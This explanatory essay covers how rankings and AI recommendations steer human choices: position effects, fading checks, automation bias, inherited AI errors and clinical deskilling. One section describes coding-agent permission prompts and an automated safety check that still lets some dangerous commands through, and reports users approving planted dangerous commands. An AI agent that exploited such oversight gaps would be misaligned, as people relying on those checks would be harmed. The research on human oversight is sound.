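Now suppose the system scores suppliers out of 100, and the top five score 90.4, 90.3, 90.2, 90.1 and 90.0. The gap between first and fifth is 0.4 points, which could easily be smaller than the error in the delivery forecasts behind the scores. Yet the buyer looks at the first supplier more than four times as often as the fifth. Sorting keeps only the order of the scores, so a gap of 40 points would have produced the same difference in attention. Because the 200 orders are similar, a supplier that narrowly comes fifth on one will often come fifth on the next.

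In the full cascade model, the probability that a buyer moves on to the next supplier depends on what the buyer has just seen. If the first four suppliers are poor, the buyer is more likely to reach the fifth. The position-based model instead gives each place a fixed chance of attention, regardless of what is listed above it. The choice of model affects how well click data can be corrected for the effect of place. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) used simulated clicks to test a correction built on the position-based model, and found that it worked considerably worse when the simulated users behaved in a cascade-like way.

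Real people also search lists out of order. In the experiments in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (Fong, Natan and Pantle, 2024), participants clicked on products in a list to learn more about them. In 62 per cent of the searches with more than one click, the participant went back up the list to open a product they had skipped. They had some reason to skip, because the list already showed part of each product's value. The cascade model therefore fits a buyer who takes the first acceptable supplier better than it fits one who compares several.

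### What happens when the order is random

Researchers cannot tell from ordinary records how much an option's position matters, because the options at the top are usually better. They need lists ordered without regard to quality. In a field experiment, the online travel agency Expedia showed shuffled results to a randomly chosen group of people searching for hotels. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 searches from November 2012 to June 2013, about a third of them with shuffled results.

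In the shuffled lists, an average hotel got a click about 4 per cent of the times it appeared. After allowing for price, star rating and other features, hotels in the first five places were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than hotels in 21st place or below. The advantage was 2.7 points for places six to ten and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20.

Once someone had clicked on a hotel, however, its position in the list made no measurable difference to whether they booked it. About 7 per cent of clicks on the shuffled lists led to a booking, and any difference in that rate between the top five positions and those after the 20th was probably smaller than 0.6 percentage points. Position affected bookings by changing which hotels people looked at.

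On Expedia's own ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. Using those records to measure the effect of position would therefore mix it up with the effect of being a better match. Earlier studies without random ordering put the value of a position as high as $35, while the version of *The Power of Rankings* published in 2018 puts it at $1.92 on average.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data omit people who looked at a shuffled list and clicked nothing. It also included a disproportionate number of searches that ended in a booking. Ursu could still compare positions within the shuffled lists, but the results may not hold for everyone who saw one.

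Employers in an online labour market behaved in much the same way, although they were deciding for a business. In *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) studied a platform that let applicants bid for one of the top three places in an employer's list of applications. The platform randomly chose which employers would see the winning bidders at the top. Employers in the control group, whose lists were not reordered by the bids, still hired bidders about twice as often as other applicants, which means the bidders were stronger candidates to begin with.

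Filippas and colleagues could therefore subtract this difference and isolate the effect of position in the list. Moving bidders to the top without labelling them as having paid raised their chance of being hired by 32.5 per cent. Adding a label that disclosed the payment brought the increase to 40.8 per cent. Applicants at the top were more likely to get an interview but, once interviewed, were no more likely to get the job.

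Employers did not hire more people overall, so applicants at the top gained at the expense of those further down. The workers employers hired were not detectably worse, but this may partly reflect who was bidding. If the platform had moved weak applicants to the top, employers might have hired worse workers.

These results suggest that a good supplier in twelfth place loses mainly because the purchasing team's buyers do not open its profile. If they did, its low rank might matter little. But neither experiment had one person make almost the same choice 200 times, and a buyer who already knows all 20 suppliers may rely less on the ranking.

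### Do people simply trust a good ranking?

The effect of position may not be a failure of attention, since starting at the top is sensible if a ranking is usually good. Expedia did not tell people that it had shuffled their hotels, so they may have believed the first one was the best match. The employers had similar grounds for trusting the order of their applications.

Ursu tried to rule out the explanation that people click less on lower-placed hotels because they expect them to be worse. In many Expedia searches, the fifth place went to an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount. This moved Expedia's fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth place on the page without changing its rank, so its apparent quality should have stayed the same. People still clicked on it less. Ursu concluded that a lower place reduces clicks by making a hotel take more effort to examine, regardless of what people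 expect to find.

That conclusion depends on people judging a hotel by its rank among the hotels, not by its place on the page. Fong and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because their participants were more likely to return to a place in the list where they had just found a good product, but no more likely to try the places next to it. If travellers also form expectations about particular places on the screen, an advertisement that moves a hotel down could change what they expect of it.

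Fong and colleagues tested the objection more directly by telling some people that the order was random. In their first experiment, 961 participants repeatedly chose from lists of ten products. Each product had a visible bonus, worth about 20 points on average, and a hidden bonus, worth about 40. Participants could click to reveal a hidden bonus, but each click deducted one point. One group saw a random order and knew it was random. A second group also saw a random order, and a third saw products with high hidden bonuses near the top, but neither was told how the lists were ordered.

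People favoured the top of the list even when they knew the order was random. A second experiment, with 3,533 participants and lists of 20 products, confirmed this. Participants who knew the order was random were more than twice as likely to click on the first product as on the tenth. This lowered their scores, because the order gave no information and the best plan was to start with the largest visible bonus. Participants who started at the top gave up 1.7 more points of visible bonus than those who started in tenth place.

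Fong and colleagues attribute 65 per cent of the difference in clicks between first and tenth place to beliefs about quality, among participants in the first experiment who saw an informative ranking. They attribute the other 35 per cent to the extra effort or attention needed to look further down. Trusting the informative ranking also helped people score higher in the second experiment, where those who had it earned about 70 points a round, compared with 67 for those who knew the order was random.

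So the objection is largely right about a good ranking, at least in this task. The proportions could be quite different elsewhere. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* (Dubé, Morozov and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the effect of display advertisements came from visibility, and a smaller but significant share came from changed beliefs.

The distinction matters most when a ranking gets worse, because people can revise a mistaken belief, but reading to the bottom of a list takes the same effort whatever they believe. In another part of the second experiment, Fong and colleagues moved the two products with the lowest hidden bonuses to the top of a previously good list without telling participants. Participants responded by opening more products. The estimated loss to consumers was 0.84 per cent, a quarter of the 3.3 per cent predicted by a model that ignored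 learning.

Participants took time to learn, however. When the order secretly became random after ten rounds, they were as likely in the next round to click on the first product as people whose ranking was still good. They found out a product's value within seconds of clicking on it, but a buyer may wait weeks to learn whether a supplier delivers on time, and so would probably adjust more slowly.

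*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested in a laboratory how far people adjust when they know that the algorithm ranking their options has changed. Schleef first measured how much risk each of 284 participants was willing to take. The participants then chose repeatedly from lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with stated probabilities. One algorithm ordered the lotteries purely by their value to the participant. The other also factored in the cost to an imaginary platform, so it favoured lotteries that suited the participant's taste for risk but paid less on average. Labels showed which algorithm was in use but did not explain how either one worked.

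Participants chose the top lottery 44.6 per cent of the time under the helpful algorithm and 21.3 per cent under the biased one. Their choices were also about two places further down the biased lists, so they clearly noticed a difference. They spent about 18 seconds a round in both cases, but the lotteries they chose from the biased lists were worth $0.70 less on average. Schleef did not shuffle the lists, so the study cannot separate the effect of a lottery's place from the effect of its quality. It does suggest that people partly discount a bad ranking without examining the options for longer.

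Some of the $0.70 was beyond participants' control, because each algorithm started with 20 lotteries and displayed only its top ten. Even a participant who read the whole list could not choose a better lottery that the biased algorithm had left out.

### When a language model names three suppliers

Suppose the purchasing team replaces its ranked screen with a language model. The buyer types in what the order requires, and the model returns three suppliers with a sentence about each. The other 17 are still permitted, but the buyer will consider one only after remembering it, asking for more names or opening the full list.

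Buyers using the ranked screen, who had a 0.7 chance of moving on from each supplier to the next, looked at suppliers about 666 times over the year's 200 orders. The top three accounted for 438 of those views and the other 17 for about 228. If buyers now read all of the top three names on every order and stop there, they look at suppliers 600 times, nearly as often as before, but never look at the other 17.

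A short answer that lists three suppliers can be an improvement on the ranked screen, where the buyer saw the third supplier on only 49 per cent of orders. If the best supplier for an order is usually among the three, the buyer is more likely to find it with the short answer. If the best supplier comes fifth, its chance of being seen drops from 24 per cent on the ranked screen to zero.

The cut-off also makes small differences in score matter more. On the ranked screen, the buyer saw the third supplier on 98 orders and the fourth on about 69. With only three names, the buyer sees the third on 200 orders and the fourth on none, even if their scores differ by only a tenth of a point. A ranked list at least shows that there are other suppliers to look at, while an answer with three names may not show that a fourth came close.

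The buyer can try to think of others, but seeing examples can make this harder because people tend to stay close to them. Design researchers call this fixation. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which designers who saw AI-generated examples were more likely to fixate on them and so explored fewer alternatives. Heydari argues that a suggestion may stay in a person's mind after it is removed from the screen. If so, a buyer who reads the three names before trying to draw up an independent shortlist may already be leaning towards them.

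Designers have to invent their alternatives, whereas the purchasing team has a list of 20 suppliers that anyone can open. Fixation is therefore likely to be a smaller problem when the buyer chooses a supplier than when the buyer asks the model for ways to use less packaging, because there is no complete list of those.

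## How repetition turns acceptance into habit

In the first weeks with the ranking, a buyer may open supplier A's profile, compare its price with last month's and ring the plant about delivery dates. By autumn, after seeing the same screen 150 times, the buyer may accept A while talking to a colleague. This can happen even if the ranking is no better than before and departing from it is no harder.

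### How checking fades

The process starts with a recurring cue, here an order screen that shows a familiar name at the top about four times a week. Accepting that name takes a second and usually works out, while checking it takes ten minutes and rarely changes the decision. The buyer notices this and starts to skip checks, first on small orders and then on most. After enough repetitions, accepting becomes a habit, and the buyer clicks on seeing the screen without considering whether to check.

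Until that last step, the buyer still judges whether a check is worth ten minutes, and could decide differently on hearing that the system had got worse. Once acceptance is a habit, it no longer depends on that judgement, so it changes more slowly.

A simple model illustrates how quickly checking could decline. Suppose the buyer checks 90 per cent of recommendations at first, and each order that passes without trouble lowers the chance of checking the next one by 2 per cent of its current level. After *n* such orders the chance is 0.9 × 0.98ⁿ, which is 74 per cent after 10 orders, 33 per cent after 50 and 12 per cent after 100. If only checked orders lower the chance, it takes 50 uneventful checks to reach 33 per cent, or about 95 orders. The 2 per cent is invented, and real people are unlikely to decline so smoothly. Still, a buyer could lose most of the inclination to check without noticing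 a change from one order to the next.

Checking less can be reasonable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information according to its expected value and the cost of getting it. Suppose a check costs €10 of the buyer's time and catches any error, and an undetected error costs €400. Checking all 200 orders costs €2,000. If the system is wrong on one order in 20, the checks prevent ten errors worth €4,000. If it is wrong on one in 100, they prevent two errors worth €800, and a buyer who stops checking every order saves the company money.

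In research on how people work with machines, complacency has a narrower meaning than not checking. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions require that a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. Automation bias is a related term for the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence against it.

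### Why a reliable system's errors are easier to miss

The same model can be used to compare systems of different reliability. Suppose the buyer eventually learns of every error, because the delivery goes wrong, and then returns to checking 90 per cent of recommendations until the habit sets in again.

| System is wrong on | Errors in 200 orders | Chance that the buyer checks a wrong recommendation | Errors missed |
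|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10th order | 20 | 75% | 5.0 |
| Every 50th order | 4 | 33% | 2.7 |
| Every 100th order | 2 | 12% | 1.8 |
| Every 200th order | 1 | 2% | 1.0 |

The best system in the table makes 95 per cent fewer errors than the worst, but the buyer misses only 80 per cent fewer. It is still the better system unless its one error costs more than five times as much as an ordinary one. The buyer would miss more errors if the missed ones stayed hidden, because nothing would prompt the buyer to start checking again.

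Laboratory research supports the basic pattern. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of extremely reliable systems, which fail once in ten million hours of use, tend to underestimate the possibility of an error.

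Trust in the machine only partly explains complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, so a buyer with 15 orders waiting may check less than one with a single order. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was, so making a system less reliable would be a poor way to keep its users alert.

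The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

### How a practised answer hides a simpler one

Habit can also keep people from noticing a better option even when the recommendation is correct. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated something similar in 1942 with problems about water jars. In one problem, participants had jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units and had to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the smallest twice. After several problems with the same solution, they got jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and had to measure out 18. The practised method works here (39 − 15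 − 3 − 3), but filling the first and third jars is much simpler. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while nearly everyone who had not found the short one.

Because the long method gave the right answer, participants had no reason to look for another method. Supplier A may likewise deliver on time at a fair price all year, so the buyer has no complaint that would lead them to discover that B would have been cheaper.

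Luchins thought that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. The students then had two problems that either the practised method or a shorter method could solve, one that only the shorter method could solve, and two more that either could solve.

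| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that needed the short method | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Luchins was partly right, since one practice problem accounts for most of the drop in the first row of results. Longer practice mattered more once the old method had failed. Students with one practice problem mostly found the short method when they needed it and kept using it. Of the students with 40 practice problems, fewer than half found it, and fewer than a third used it on both of the last two problems. Each group had only about 14 students, so the percentages are rough, but the overall decline was statistically clear.

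Eye-tracking suggests that the old method gets in people's way by holding their attention. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes recent work in which people who failed to switch methods kept looking at the parts of the problem used in the old solution. For a buyer, the equivalent would be looking only at A's profile when an order calls for something A does badly.

Luchins also found that a warning could weaken the habit and pressure could strengthen it. After being warned not to be "blind", more than half of the practised participants used the simplest method on the remaining problems. In a school class whose pupils believed that a timed test would count towards their grades, nearly all stuck to the long method. These puzzles take less than a minute, whereas a buyer has months to notice an alternative and colleagues who may point it out.

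### How soon people settle into a pattern

The water-jar experiments forced people to use one method by giving them problems with only one solution, whereas chatbot users can phrase a request however they like. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined 139,535 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated the task in each session's first message, such as writing a story, from the wording around it, such as "can you please".

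People kept bringing new types of task but soon stopped trying new types of phrasing. Among the 2,032 most regular users, the average person settled on two to four types of phrasing within about five sessions. Zhu and colleagues' fitted curves imply that after 20 sessions this person had brought about 14 types of task but used only three or four types of phrasing. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, the narrowing largely disappeared, so it was not just a result of having more sessions to compare.

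Users tended to reuse wording from their early sessions. Those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29 per cent of later ones, compared with 2.5 per cent for everyone else. Across 13 such words and phrases, users who wrote one early were between 5.7 and 49.4 times more likely to use it later. For a comma or an arbitrary letter, the ratio was a little over two.

Early use of "please" may predict later use simply because polite people say it throughout. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that gives each user a personal tendency to use a word, and early use still predicted later use strongly. But the model treats that tendency as unrelated to whether the person used the word early on, and the two would be related if polite people say "please" from the start. The data are correlational, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, and cannot establish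 that the first few sessions caused the later pattern.

Each user's messages became more similar to one another, while the differences between users stayed about as large as before. This fits a process in which somewhat accidental first attempts become personal routines. It gives no sign that everyone was gradually discovering the best way to write a request.

Changing systems seemed to loosen the routines. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as it became available, their wording shifted significantly, by about as much as a newcomer's wording varies. But these people chose to switch, and may have been in the mood to experiment. The models are also now several generations old. The study looked at how people asked for help and did not measure whether they accepted the answers, so it is better evidence for how fast routines form than for how often people check advice.

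### Approving a coding agent's work

Coding agents provide more direct evidence about acceptance. These AI systems write and run software, and many ask the user's permission before actions such as running a command or changing a file. A user may face hundreds of similar requests in a day, more than the purchasing team handles in a year.

Anthropic published usage data for its agent Claude Code in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 to 9 per cent of the agent's work steps.

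If experienced users had merely stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted the agent less, not more. Anthropic attributes the difference to how they supervise. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but it means the extra interruptions partly replace refusals that beginners could make when asked for approval, so they don't prove that experienced users catch more errors.

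The rise in automatic approval has at least three possible explanations. One is habit. Another is justified trust, because users learn which tasks the agent does well and the agent itself improves. The third is selection, because people who were unhappy with the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic adds, in a text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the rise may reflect users changing the settings to suit themselves, which they can do once without forming a habit of clicking "yes".

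Following the same people over time reduces the problem of selection. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's 2025 reviews (11,429 in all), the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Of the reviewers, 52 per cent became more approving and 28 per cent became less so. When all the reviews were ordered by the reviewer's experience, the gap was larger, with approval at 27.9 per cent in the first tenth and 42.4 per cent in the last, though the people who reviewed most probably dominate the last tenth.

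Reviewers also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on the code, and those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habit, arguing that a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. The typical submission did not get smaller, and reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything, since approval of code written by people fell over the same months. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the study did not measure the quality of the agents' code, which weakens the argument for habit.

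That gap also prevents it from measuring a habituation effect, which is the difference in results between receiving a recommendation after long exposure and receiving it for the first time. A higher approval rate shows that behaviour changed, but not whether the change made the software worse.

Interviews support the idea that habit plays some part. Software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Some repeated approvals therefore come from tiredness or time pressure, even when the person's trust in the agent has not grown.

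### When the software does the checking

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team users to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check now allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Business customers could at first choose whether to adopt the new mode, and in October Anthropic announced that the mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

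The change reversed the default, so an action that once waited for the user now proceeds unless the check blocks it. Automatic approval figures from before and after August are therefore not comparable, because a new user can now run every session with automatic approval without having chosen it.

Anthropic justified the change partly by pointing to habit. Users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests. That alone is weak evidence of habit, because most requests were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they were willing to question its work.

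The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The habit account predicts this decline, which occurred over roughly the same number of repetitions as in the invented example of the buyer. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. The results also come from a company explaining its own product decision. As the software developer Simon Willison points out, the check still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. A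 user who no longer sees any requests can catch those only by watching the agent work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Three weeks of compulsory use

*How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, tests whether forcing people to follow a system for a while is enough to make them continue, as it should be if acceptance depends only on repetition. The field experiment took place at an online education company in China, where sales workers booked trial lessons for prospective pupils. The workers could choose a teacher themselves or let an algorithm choose, and they used the algorithm for only about 21 per cent of bookings, often for the pupils least likely to sign up.

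In 2019 the company divided 171 workers into three groups for three weeks. The first had to use the algorithm, the second had to book by hand, and the third could still choose. In the following month, when everyone could choose, the earlier requirement raised the first group's use of the algorithm by 15.8 percentage points relative to the third group. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, written by one of the researchers, adds that the effect did not fade.

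Cao and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to learning. In the group forced to use the algorithm, workers whose sales improved more during the three weeks tended to use it more afterwards, a link that was absent in the group with free choice. The forced group also began to use it for more promising pupils, which repetition alone would not explain as easily. The algorithm did not significantly raise sales during the trial, so workers probably learned that it did no worse than they did.

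Before the trial, by contrast, behaviour looked habitual. A worker's use of the algorithm depended on their use the previous day or week, and not detectably on how well it had performed. Three weeks of compulsory use gave workers evidence of its performance that they had not been collecting themselves. The test for learning is not conclusive, and habit may also have contributed. The test relies on about 50 workers in the forced group, and the result weakened when the researchers measured the improvement in sales differently.

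Mandatory use may not always work so well. Workplace Insight's *Mandatory use of AI technology dampens people’s enthusiasm for the stuff* describes a review of research on teams, which favours voluntary adoption. The experiment in China would probably have turned out differently with a bad algorithm, because the workers would have learned they were right to avoid it.

### False alarms and lost trust

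People can also learn through repetition to ignore a system. Suppose the purchasing software warns of a possible late delivery on 40 orders a year, and only two of those orders arrive late. A buyer who investigates every warning will waste the effort 38 times and may well stop reading them, a response known as alert fatigue. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they recur.

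Alert fatigue and complacency both begin with checks that rarely turn anything up. They lead to opposite results because the easiest response to a ranked list is to accept the top supplier, while the easiest response to a warning is to dismiss it. A coding agent's permission request is a kind of warning, but people dismiss it by approving it, so fatigue there produces more acceptance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that some users let the agent take every action without asking because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

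People may also lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises work by Dietvorst and colleagues on algorithm aversion, in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. This aversion can sustain itself. The sales workers in China gave the algorithm mostly unpromising pupils, few of whom signed up, which seemed to confirm the workers' doubts.

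An older habit can also prevail over a newer recommendation, as it apparently did when Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their previous ways of setting bail.

Whether people adjust their trust in an adviser depends heavily on feedback. In four experiments on repeated advice, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people came to rely more on good advisers than on bad ones only when they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

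The purchasing team learns about some of the ranking's errors but not others. If supplier A delivers late, the warehouse staff notice, and the buyer may distrust the ranking for weeks. If supplier B would have been €40 cheaper on each of 30 orders, the company has lost €1,200, but no one finds out because nobody asked B for a price. The team could overreact to one late delivery yet keep accepting a ranking that costs it money.

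## What people carry over when the recommendation is removed

Suppose that after a year the company switches off the ranking, and buyers see the 20 suppliers in random order with no scores. If they immediately choose as they would have if the system had never existed, the pattern was reversible, because only the displayed ranking was sustaining it. If they keep ordering from supplier A when another supplier would be better, their past choices are still narrowing their present ones, as path dependence requires.

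The test has limits. Buyers may stay with supplier A because the ranking taught them, correctly, that A is good. Removing the recommendation also tests only for changes in the buyers, so it can miss other reasons the pattern continues. If supplier B has stopped quoting for the company's orders, buyers could keep choosing A without being attached to it.

### A missing tool, a lost skill or a borrowed preference

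Suppose the buyers chose the best supplier on 80 per cent of orders with the ranking, and on 60 per cent after it was removed. At another office of the same company, buyers who have never had the ranking also choose the best supplier on 60 per cent of orders. The first office has lost a useful tool, but its buyers are no worse at their job than if they had never had it.

If the buyers manage only 50 per cent, they themselves have probably changed. Mistakes of every kind, such as misread delivery terms and forgotten freight costs, would suggest they are out of practice. If nearly all the extra mistakes are choices of A on orders where the ranking used to overrate it, the buyers have adopted the system's preferences, and may read a quotation as well as ever. More practice should help buyers who have lost skill, but those who have adopted the system's preferences need to learn that A is overrated.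 The buyers might also manage 70 per cent, if the ranking taught them something useful. The skilling effect is this difference in unaided results between people who used a system and people who never did, and it can be positive or negative.

Results can depend heavily on a tool without any detectable loss of skill, as in an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed its data from 44 classrooms. Students who practised with an AI tutor scored 36 points out of 100 higher on the practice problems than students without AI. The two groups scored about the same in an exam minutes later, when nobody could use AI.

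Other classes practised with a less restricted version of the chatbot. They scored 14 points higher in practice but 5 points lower in the exam, and Bastani and colleagues reported the exam result as harm to learning. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues allowed for the small number of classrooms, the plausible range for the exam result ran from 12 points lower to 1.5 points higher, so the experiment does not establish harm, though the harm may be real.

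### Repeating an AI's mistake after the AI has gone

The clearest evidence that people adopt a system's preferences comes from an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. A simulated AI system labelled each sample "positive" or "negative", and it was always wrong about samples with 40 per cent dark cells and right about all the others.

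The first of three experiments, with 169 students, tested only whether people followed the bad advice. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples it got wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The other two experiments removed the AI. In one, 199 people recruited online classified 60 samples with or without its help, and then everyone classified 25 more unaided. In the other, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, and half of them did the unaided samples first.

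In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the 60-and-25 design with 86 medical students, half of whom had the AI's help at first. Nobody told the students during either part whether their answers were right. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | With the AI | After its removal | People who had not yet used the AI |
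|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people online | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people online | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2025, 86 medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |

People who had never had the AI rarely made these errors, so its absence cannot explain them. The errors do not fit a general loss of skill either, because the medical students who had used the AI made almost no errors after its removal on all the other samples with a correct answer, while the control group got about 2 per cent wrong. Previous users had also learned the direction of the AI's mistake. When samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so no correct answer, they chose the category that matched the AI's error 76 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent in the control group.

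The slightly higher accuracy on other samples may have the same cause as the errors. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the AI's mistake amounts to a shifted dividing line. If the correct rule is that more than 50 per cent dark cells means positive, a student who has learned from the AI to draw the line at about 35 per cent will get the 40 per cent samples wrong, but will find the 60 per cent samples easier because they are now further from the line. The published significance test also overstates the certainty of the gain, because it treated every answer as independent although each student gave many.

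In the third experiment of 2023, 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, but noticing did not fully protect people. Starting without the AI did not protect them either. Participants who worked unaided first got 7 per cent of the critical samples wrong, and 37 per cent once the AI began advising them.

Warnings can reduce the errors people carry over from an AI's advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the AI was removed, these participants misclassified about 14 per cent of the critical samples, compared with about 28 per cent for those who weren't warned. In a further experiment, however, warned participants still made more errors than people who never had the AI's advice.

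In 2023, Vicente and Matute offered two explanations for the continued errors. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The first would explain why errors fell by about half in one experiment after the AI was removed. The second better fits the other experiment, in which errors did not fall significantly, and also explains the answers on evenly divided samples. The difference would matter to the purchasing team because buyers who had only stopped looking might recover within a few orders, but those who had learned a wrong rule might apply it carefully for months.

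### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using such a system but examined some patients without it. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

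Both figures come from examinations done without AI, so the loss of the tool alone does not explain the fall. The doctors may have become less skilled or less attentive. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI, which is a possible mechanism.

The evidence for a loss of skill is still weak, because Budzyń and colleagues observed ordinary practice without randomly assigning doctors or patients. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the season or an unrelated trend may have affected detection. The review treats the result as an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI.

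A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory test.

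| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its own starting point. The less experienced doctors' apparent remaining gain almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination.

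The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on it, since they found no more polyps with it than without.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a decline. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish decline. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, so their results are especially uncertain.

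Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, though three years of practice might have had that effect anyway.

### Why an earlier date is a poor comparison

People's skills change whether or not they use AI. They gain experience, forget things and face new kinds of cases. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore define what a system leaves behind by comparing two histories:

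effect at time *t* = the person's state at *t* after using the system − the person's state at *t* after a different history

Time *t* is measured from the end of use. The "state" can include skill, judgement, reliance on advice and acquired biases, which may change in different directions. No one can experience both histories, so researchers compare the averages of similar groups, preferably formed at random.

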